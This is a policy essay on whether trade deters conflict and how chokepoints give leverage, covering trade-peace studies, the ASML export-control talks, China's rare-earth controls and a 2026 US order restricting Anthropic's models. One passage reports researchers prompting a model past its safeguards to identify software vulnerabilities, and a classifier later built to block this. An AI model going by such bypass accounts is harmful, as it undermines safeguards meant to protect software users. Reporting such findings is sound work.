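Researchers have studied single cases such as the European Coal and Steel Community, and have also compared thousands of pairs of countries, some of which traded heavily and some hardly at all. These comparisons provide evidence on whether a country will avoid a conflict if it has something to lose from one. Other studies examine whether a country can use others' dependence on it to win concessions.

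### Do trading partners fight less?

The usual argument for peace through trade is that war interrupts trade, so two countries that earn more from each other have more to lose by fighting. To test this, researchers treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation and check whether pairs with more trade had fewer militarised disputes, in which one government threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Most studies count disputes because full wars are too rare to give reliable results.

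Russett and Oneal's *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999) found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992, but did find one among pairs with a realistic chance of fighting, mainly neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Bolivia and Mongolia have stayed at peace without trading much because neither could easily reach the other. Their book *Triangulating Peace* (2001) found that pairs whose trade, relative to the size of their economies, was one standard deviation higher had a yearly risk of a dispute between a third and a half lower.

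Suppose a pair of states has a 3% chance of a dispute each year. Cutting that risk by 40% brings it down to 1.8%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one dispute falls from 46% to 30%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves a substantial risk.

Lee and Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), used 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000 and also found that trade promotes peace. Trade between two countries had the most effect when they were neighbours. Openness to global trade also helped, but more when the countries were far apart. This second result has weaker theoretical support, because a country with many trading partners loses less by breaking with any one of them.

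Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for an earlier period, 1870 to 1938. The data include 14,341 observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, especially when it was mutual, but very close economic ties were associated with more. Trade had no detectable effect on wars, although with just 14 wars, only a very large effect could be detected.

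Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. Barbieri divided a country's trade with its partner by the country's total trade. Russett and Oneal divided it by the size of the country's economy. An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total trade | 100 | 800 |
| Trade with the partner | 50 | 80 |
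| Share of total trade (Barbieri) | 50% | 10% |
| Share of economy (Russett and Oneal) | 5% | 8% |

Barbieri's measure makes A look five times as dependent as B, while the other makes B look more dependent. Barbieri's measure equals the other divided by the country's openness (its total trade as a share of its economy), so it tends to be high in closed economies. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, tested both on the same data. Disputes became more likely as trade with a partner rose as a share of total trade, and less likely as it rose as a share of the economy, which was enough to explain the conflicting results.

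Trade as a share of the economy is the better measure of what a country would lose in a war. But Barbieri's measure still has some value, because a country that does half its trade with one partner would struggle to replace that partner. Her results may partly reflect the dangers of relying on a single supplier or customer.

In 2007, Erik Gartzke shifted attention from trade to capital with his argument for a "capitalist peace". He argued that rich countries gain little by conquering land, because much of their wealth comes from skills and finance that an invader cannot easily seize. Open capital markets also help prevent conflict, because investors pull their money out when a government makes threats. A leader who carries on regardless shows that the threats are serious, so the two sides are less likely to misjudge each other. Once Gartzke accounted for development, open markets and similar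 foreign policies, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference to peace. In a 2005 chapter for the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, he had estimated that economic freedom was about 50 times as effective as democracy at reducing conflict.

That comparison was fragile. In 2011 Allan Dafoe found that democracy's effect had disappeared because of missing observations (from before 1966 and from some communist countries), the way Gartzke controlled for regions, and a mistake in how he accounted for the passage of time. Dafoe mainly criticized the finding about democracy, so open markets may still reduce conflict. That would only modestly support Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership, because Gartzke studied how freely money could cross borders, which is very different from a rival government owning shares in a country's most important company.

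### The fear of losing access later

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade encourages peace when leaders expect it to continue, and encourages aggression when a country depends on trade that it expects to lose. In his view, a government with such fears may go to war even while it gains a great deal from trade.

Suppose a country gains 10 units a year from a foreign supply but would lose 30 if the supplier cut it off, because it has closed its own factories. The trade is worth having only if the country thinks the supply is at least 75% likely to continue. Below that, it would rather never have become dependent, even while the trade remains as profitable as before. Japan is the best-known example of this danger. It bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked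 Pearl Harbor that December.

Copeland studied 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. According to Responsible Statecraft, he concluded that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong role in 30 of them. He also reports that 86.7% of cases support his theory. That percentage matches 26 cases out of 30 but no whole number out of 40, so he seems to have left out the periods in which interdependence mattered little. The theory's success rate across all 40 would then be 65%.

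Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), doubts that such percentages mean much. Copeland divides the Cold War into 11 cases but counts the Napoleonic Wars as one. He dismisses economic causes for the European wars of 1792 to 1801 based on two citations. More seriously, Copeland studies only crises, wars and the periods before them. This leaves out countries that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, and trade may have helped keep that peace. Fordham also points out that by 1941 assassinations and other pressures had filled Japan's government with uncompromising leaders. Different leaders might have made concessions after the loss of oil.

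Even so, Fordham thinks Copeland is right that expected trade matters. The opportunity-cost argument should have been based on expected trade, since war deprives a country of trade it would otherwise have had in the future. But expectations are hard to observe. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno 2017) suggests studying their effects indirectly, through geography and differences in countries' resources.

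For AI, the reliability of a stake may therefore matter more than its size. A country that has rebuilt its economy around American models and expects to lose access to them could feel more threatened than one that never had it. Copeland's evidence comes from great powers, which could fight for what they needed. A middle power in the same position would be more likely to look for another supplier or give in.

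### Why cause is hard to establish

Countries that get on well trade more, so peace may cause trade as well as result from it. Companies avoid investing where they expect a war. Fighting also reduces trade significantly, according to a Cato Institute research brief. Distance, alliances and wealth affect both trade and conflict, so they can make the two look more closely connected than they are.

Because conflict may also reduce trade, some studies estimate both effects at once, with one equation for how trade affects conflict and another for how conflict affects trade. Two earlier studies that allowed for both effects had cast doubt on whether trade promotes peace. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) argues that one of them did not properly account for distance and the other did not properly account for countries' size. With these changes, it finds that trade reduces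 conflict and that conflict reduces trade.

In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues study how trade affects conflict by using advances in air transport, which helped some pairs of countries more than others. Aircraft can fly over land that ships have to sail around, so cheaper air freight increases trade more between Germany and Japan than between two countries with a direct sea route. This extra trade has nothing to do with how well the governments get on. Using data from 1962 to 2014, they find that it made conflicts less likely and less intense.

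The method works only if better air transport affects conflict through trade alone. Aircraft also carry tourists, migrants and soldiers, any of whom might change the chance of a conflict. Still, two quite different methods both suggest that trade reduces conflict on average, which makes that conclusion more likely than not.

The average may not apply to a superpower and a much smaller country. In the model in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (Hegre 2004), trade discourages conflict most clearly between countries of fairly similar size. Most middle powers are far smaller than the United States. Trade can also change which side is stronger. *Microchips and sneakers* (Zeng 2024) examines this problem alongside trade's peaceful effects. Selling advanced chips to a rival gives both countries a reason to avoid war, but also helps the rival catch up.

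A more basic limitation is that these studies measure conflict rather than domination. If a small country depends so heavily on a large one that it gives in to every demand, no dispute begins and the year counts as peaceful. The studies therefore give some support to the idea that economic ties would discourage an attack on a rival's data centres, but almost none to the idea that such ties would stop a leading country from dictating terms to everyone else.

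### The side that can do without the trade

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a large country can use trade to control smaller ones. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports and supplied more than half of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy but done little harm to Germany's. Bulgarian exporters also had good reason to press their government to stay on good terms with Germany.

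Hirschman concluded that power goes to the side that can more easily do without the trade. This depends on how much each country would lose if the trade stopped and how long it would need to find a substitute. The trade's dollar value is a poor guide to either, because losing a billion dollars' worth of T-shirts is much easier to bear than losing a billion dollars' worth of a medicine that nobody else makes.

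A country can gain power by becoming harder to replace or by making its suppliers easier to replace. Britain is weak on both counts in cloud computing. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), reports that Amazon and Microsoft take about 70–80% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Britain accounts for only about 3% of global demand, so the companies need Britain far less than it needs them. Singapore has more choice in AI models, because software now lets customers switch models without rebuilding their systems.

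Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended Hirschman's argument from pairs of countries to networks in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Finance, the internet and many supply chains run through a few hubs, partly because everyone benefits from joining the system that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs suitable laws and capable officials.

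A government can sometimes control who uses a hub located in another country. Banks arrange most international payments through SWIFT, a messaging company based in Belgium. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, when the United States and the EU both wanted this, and again in 2018, when the United States wanted it and European governments did not. The United States could threaten SWIFT and its member banks because they needed access to the American financial system. The Netherlands' control over ASML has a similar weakness.

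### The talks over ASML's machines

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose export controls on the Netherlands "because the Americans need us too". Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests that claim through interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks on the research. The post previews a forthcoming paper, so its conclusions are provisional.

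ASML should be close to an ideal chokepoint. It makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. A laser produces the light by striking droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to 220,000°C. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. Developing the technology cost tens of billions of dollars, and ASML's engineers work alongside customers' machines because some repairs take experience that nobody can learn from a manual. Canon has spent years on an alternative that stamps the pattern onto the chip, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

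The talks were mainly about DUV immersion machines, an older type for which ASML's only competitor is Nikon of Japan. Export controls had covered EUV machines since 2019, and the United States now wanted to stop China from buying the best DUV machines too.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks its allies to do the same |
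| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over some of ASML's less advanced machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences that had let ASML continue selling some advanced machines to China |
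| September 2024 | The Netherlands imposes its own controls on the less advanced machines, which replace the American ones |
| December 2024 | The United States adds controls on sending ASML machines to China from other countries |

The United States usually claims authority over a foreign product only if American parts make up at least 25% of its value. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for the less advanced ASML machines that would be used to make advanced chips, so that a single American part was enough.

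Interviewees agreed that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. The Dutch had a lot to lose, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and made 70% of its DUV immersion sales that year in China.

There are some signs that the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, at particular cost to the equipment maker Lam Research, and a senior official called this a "down payment" on allied support. The Dutch also gained time. New licences in September 2023 let ASML keep shipping to China until January, and it sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The American claim of authority also let the Dutch tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. Interviewees credited the government's skilled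 technical officials, its close work with ASML and Rutte's personal attention, as well as ASML's importance.

These gains look less impressive than they first appear. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the restrictions to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. When the Americans learned about the extra shipments, they complained, and the Dutch soon revoked the licences. Several former American officials regretted not pushing harder and sooner.

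They could have done so with the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology or software. One official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The Biden administration held back mainly because it wanted its allies to cooperate willingly. Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

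The Dutch could not easily threaten to stop deliveries because ASML itself depends on the United States. The company's EUV light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. An embargo would have hurt American companies badly, but it would also have threatened ASML's survival, and Washington could have retaliated through finance or defence. Dylan calls this American advantage structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the ability to set the rules under which others deal with one another.

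Dylan draws three conditions for leverage from the case:

1. The middle power controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing it would hurt the leading power more than the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, including in other areas such as finance and security, for as long as the dispute lasts.

ASML clearly meets the first condition, but the Netherlands probably fails the second and almost certainly the third, so confident claims about its position are hard to accept. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage", and Chatham House calls it a geopolitical bargaining chip. They are right that the Dutch could do serious harm, but the former American officials did not expect them to, so the possibility had little effect on Washington's decisions.

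One limit of the study is that former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than caution. The Dutch were also becoming warier of China at the time, and a government under pressure over something it considered vital might take more risks. The study's conclusion gives too little attention to the concern that allies would stop using American parts. That concern suggests that the Dutch and others may gain more influence by reducing their dependence on the United States than by threatening to withhold something.

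### When China withheld supplies

China used chokepoints much more successfully in 2025. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets in cars, robots and weapons. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets.

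The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve magnet exports faster and that the United States would lift those restrictions. In July Washington agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China again, reversing a decision from April. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the April decision as an example of how quickly access can change. The US commerce secretary linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

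In October 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and said that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The permission requirement copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and the two governments reached a truce at the end of the month.

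The same period saw a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech that makes simple chips costing a few cents each. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over the company's main decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks, Honda had to cut production in North America.

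| Dispute | What China conceded | What the other side conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, June and July 2025 | Faster approval of magnet exports | The United States lifted limits on chip-design software and later allowed H20 sales |
| Rare earths, October and November 2025 | A one-year suspension of the October controls, but not the April ones | The United States dropped the threatened tariff, halved an existing 20% tariff and suspended for a year a rule that extended export bans to subsidiaries |
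| Nexperia, November 2025 | Exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use | The Netherlands suspended its order, although the court's measures against the chief executive stayed in force |

China met all three of Dylan's conditions in the rare-earth dispute. Other countries could not replace its refineries quickly. The United States buys less than $200 million of rare-earth metals and compounds a year, so losing those sales meant little to China, while the shortages threatened much larger American industries. China also has a huge economy, nuclear weapons and no need for American protection. A study that measured dependence by the value of trade would have missed nearly all of this leverage.

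The Nexperia case shows that a chokepoint need not involve advanced technology. Other companies could make similar chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a new part, which was long enough to put pressure on the Netherlands. Nexperia's European factories also had some leverage, because they supplied the silicon wafers that the Chinese plant needed, and the company stopped sending them in late October. Neither half of the business could easily operate without the other, which may help explain why both governments gave some ground.

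China's success gives the Dutch little reason for confidence. They dealt with a more powerful country both times, and a chokepoint alone did not make up for the difference in power. China's example is most useful to a country that already has considerable power.

### Does leverage wear out?

A country that cuts off supplies gives its customers a strong reason to find other suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, describes leverage over AI companies as a possible "depreciating asset". A country may be able to threaten or use it only once before companies diversify. The memo covers leverage from scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and large markets for AI services.

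Rare earths suggest leverage can last longer than that. China restricted exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan paid for new mines and refineries elsewhere, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Yet China could still threaten carmakers around the world in 2025. Refining is dirty and often unprofitable, and companies hesitated to build plants because cheaper Chinese producers could drive them out of business. In July 2025 the US government bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

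How long leverage lasts probably depends on how long a substitute takes to build. A country that sells cheap electricity to data centres might lose its customers as soon as they could build elsewhere. Replacing ASML would take much longer, though AI might shorten the search for an alternative. Even a threat could start that search, so a country could lose some of its leverage without gaining anything.

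Sim and colleagues recommend keeping leverage as a deterrent rather than using it routinely. This would preserve it for longer, but other countries may not expect it to be used at all. The Dutch never used ASML against the United States, and American officials gave no sign of expecting them to. For a deterrent to work, others must believe that the country would accept the damage to itself. A country might convince them without imposing an embargo by stockpiling essential imports and lining up other suppliers, because a government would take these steps if it seriously expected retaliation.

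### Pooling chokepoints

Several middle powers together control much more of the chip supply chain than the Netherlands does alone. According to Brookings, American technology companies buy lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, materials, wafers and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Sim and colleagues advise countries to preserve this kind of leverage within allied coalitions. Stanford FSI leaves open whether countries in the same region could pool their leverage.

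Pooling would not greatly increase the damage from an embargo, because modern chips need every one of these inputs and withholding one already does much of the harm. Pooling would help more with Dylan's other two conditions. The members could share the losses, and the United States would have to retaliate against all of them at once. If the United States would lose 5 units by punishing each ally and is willing to lose 20, it can punish the Netherlands alone but not eight countries together. A larger group would also be harder to replace, since the United States would need substitutes for many products at the same time.

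Brookings expects Washington to resist even a more modest coalition that only pooled its resources. Washington could restrict advanced AI chips, add conditions to cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use its allies' need for military protection to discourage them from joining. The article therefore advises middle powers against using the supply chain to apply pressure at all. It recommends that they present mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint, while building stocks and alternatives to help them withstand pressure.

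This advice is sensible for countries that rely on the United States for their defence, but it gives up much of what pooling could achieve. Restraint helps a coalition only if the other side also sees a reason for restraint. The coalition could meet Brookings' concern by withholding supplies only if the leading country first cut off a member's AI access. This would be less provocative than using chips to win unrelated trade disputes, and members would not have to decide during each crisis what the embargo was for.

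Keeping the coalition together would still be hard. Chatham House says shared arrangements work best when countries face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. Stanford FSI expects the United States to use bilateral deals to weaken any group that tries to build an independent set of AI technologies. The United States could do the same to a supplier coalition. A company such as ASML would lose billions in sales while other members lost very little, so members would need to agree beforehand on a fund to compensate the companies and countries that lose most.

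They would also need a rule for deciding when to act. If every member had to agree, the United States could block action by winning over just one of them. A majority rule would avoid this, but the Dutch government might then have to stop ASML's exports against its wishes, and would probably refuse. The EU's anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, is a partial model. It lets a qualified majority of member governments decide that a foreign country is using economic pressure against one of them. But Japan and South Korea are outside the EU, so a coalition that included their suppliers would need a separate agreement.

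## Observed cases in AI: withdrawn access, foreign investment and rival blocs

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest systems. The public version did not return until 1 July. If supplier countries had already agreed to retaliate whenever one of them lost access to American AI, they would have had to act then. The allies had no joint threat ready, so they complained and asked for exemptions. Some governments also hold other kinds of stake, including shares in AI companies, data centres on their own soil and membership of an American or Chinese bloc.

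### The June 2026 withdrawal

Mythos is Anthropic's line of models for finding flaws in software. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began in April with about 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. The new partners included operators of power, water and health systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access.

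A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing. President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary government review of new models before release |
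| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet in Évian, France, and reach no agreement on access |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
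| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for Americans too. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the foreign Glasswing partners lost. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations had been using Mythos 5. But MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) describes the expansion as access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and reports that partners had to meet security requirements first. Some partners may have lost only the upgrade to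 Mythos 5, and others may not yet have had access to either model, so the practical damage was probably smaller than the political shock.

OpenAI's restriction was less formal. The company says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved customers one at a time, and calls this the first American frontier model launched under a government-managed access list. According to Berker's *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted a broader launch and called the change "bad news". Winter-Levy and his co-authors go further, saying the government barred OpenAI from releasing the model publicly. The difference between a request and a ban may not have mattered much, since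 the government had shut off a competitor's product in an evening two weeks earlier.

### The stated reason and the objections

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It argued that no company could release a new model if a narrow bypass justified a recall. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the test results.

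A Pentagon official publicly supported the order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes an earlier dispute that makes the motive harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. There is no direct evidence that this dispute led to the order. Still, a foreign hospital that depends on an American model could lose access to it because of a dispute between Washington and the supplier that has nothing to do with the hospital's country.

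Allied governments objected quickly. The EU said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister pointed to the danger of relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. At the summit, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order. British users lost access to Fable 5 although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards before the launch.

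The talks produced little. Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding outcome. Such an alliance would have suited companies that want to keep their foreign customers, and it would have left the final decision on access with the US government.

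### Did foreign leverage bring the models back?

When Lutnick released Mythos 5 to American organisations, he said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

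Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. It announced no similar promises to allied governments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

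The order in which users regained access also suggests that the allies had little influence. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to extend access to its foreign partners. If allied pressure had been decisive, French and Japanese power companies would have regained access sooner. Clubic reports that Washington also refused a request for a bilateral exemption.

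Some doubt remains because the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American programme for securing AI supply chains, in the last week of June. This may have encouraged Washington to be generous a few days later, but no public evidence connects the two decisions. There is also no sign that the Netherlands threatened to use ASML's machines as leverage, which fits the evidence from the earlier dispute over export controls.

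Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order also took Fable 5 away from American companies, which then had their own reasons to want it back. This accident was the allies' best protection. A government might introduce nationality checks to make sharing safer, but they would also let a future administration cut off foreigners alone and face much less opposition at home.

### What governments did next

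The US Commerce Department can still withdraw the models when it thinks this appropriate, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios report. In mid-July, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made most of those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

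The EU sent a delegation to Washington to arrange regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though a European Commission spokesman said EU laws were not up for negotiation. The Commission continued to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos while using a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. A second supplier helps if the first has a technical failure or raises its prices, but it offers little protection when the same government can restrict both.

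Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls instead of having Washington impose them. The episode also strengthened the EU's campaign to develop its own technology, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Developing it will take much longer than arranging talks. Mistral, the leading French AI company, was trying to raise money in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

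Foreign users have regained some access since then. By late November 2026, Anthropic was offering its latest cybersecurity model to vetted organisations that apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But the American government can still cancel these users' permission, which leaves them in much the same legal position as the Glasswing partners on 11 June.

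### Sovereign funds as shareholders

A share in an AI company is harder to take away than a subscription. Several governments already hold such shares through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. These holdings come closest to Bostrom's model of worldwide ownership.

| Investor | Known holding | Say over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | About $500 million of Anthropic shares, bought in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX | None: the shares carried no votes |
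| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Small minority investor |
| GIC (Singapore) | Shares in Anthropic, whose $30 billion funding round it co-led in February 2026 | Small minority investor |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion invested in xAI in February 2026, now in SpaceX shares | Very little, because Elon Musk controls SpaceX |
| Norway's oil fund | A little over 1% of Nvidia, along with stakes in thousands of other listed companies | Ordinary shareholder votes |

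These large investments buy only small shares of the companies. Anthropic's February round valued it at $380 billion, so the round's investors together bought less than 8% of the company. By June, judging by Semafor's comparison with Mistral, Anthropic was worth about $920 billion. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 0.1%.

Even a much larger holding might bring little control. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. Norway can vote its Nvidia shares, but it holds just over 1% of the company and can win only if far larger investors agree. Singapore and Abu Dhabi had both invested in Anthropic, but the June order made no exception for shareholders' countries.

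Investors without votes can still have some influence, because a company may want more of their money later. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the hope of future funding would give Gulf investors soft power over the company. He also expected that taking their money would probably enrich dictators. He wanted to limit the investors to a purely financial role, which would protect Anthropic from pressure by autocrats but also prevent their shares from becoming a check on American power.

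The race models suggest that a fund with shares in several competitors should care less about which of them wins. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it should prefer a safe victory by any of the three to a reckless one by its favourite. But MGX doesn't choose how carefully the companies test their models. An investor's preferences may not affect the race unless the investor also has votes or can credibly refuse to provide more money.

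### Data centres in the Gulf

Large data centres give a host country physical AI infrastructure. The best known is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. The planned cluster would use one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a campus that could grow to five gigawatts.

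American companies would own or control most of the computing power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement between the two governments would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the US government took a smaller first step, allowing G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules.

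Several parties could stop these data centres from working:

- The American operators could end their services, and Washington could order them to do so, as it ordered Anthropic.
- Washington could also refuse export licences for new chips and spare parts. Nvidia says that its chips contain no remote off switch, so those already installed should keep running for some time.
- The host government could cut off the electricity or send in the police.
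- An enemy could attack the buildings. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

The host therefore has some leverage, because American companies would lose expensive equipment if it seized the site. The threat of seizure is much better suited to preventing a breach than to winning concessions. A government that seized the chips would probably never get another shipment, and the ones it had would be outdated within a few years.

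G42's own chips would be a stronger stake than the American companies' share, because G42 could use them to run any model whose weights it had. Humain already takes a similar approach to software. In September 2026 it launched a platform based on an open Chinese model, according to Business Standard, even though Saudi Arabia also has a deal to buy Nvidia's chips. That platform could keep running if the US government cut off American models, but Humain would struggle without American chips, whichever country's software it used.

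### Faster racing and stronger autocrats

Critics of Gulf investment argue that it gives AI companies more money to race with. The effect depends on whether the companies could have raised the same amount elsewhere. Amodei's memo suggests that they could not easily have done so, since he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more available and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. The effect across the industry is probably smaller, because many other investors want these shares and would buy some of those that Gulf funds did not.

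The effect of investment also depends on who receives it. Funding the leading laboratory may widen its lead, but investment can also keep a third or fourth laboratory in the race. In Gan's model, the estimated risk of catastrophe is much higher with three laboratories than with two. The Gulf funds have spread their money across several laboratories, which is sensible for an investor but more dangerous in that model.

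If chips are scarce, data centres in the Gulf add less to the AI race than their size suggests, because a chip that Nvidia ships to Abu Dhabi is one it can't ship to Texas, and the world total stays the same. But if electricity is the main limit, Gulf power stations let companies run chips that would otherwise have to wait for power.

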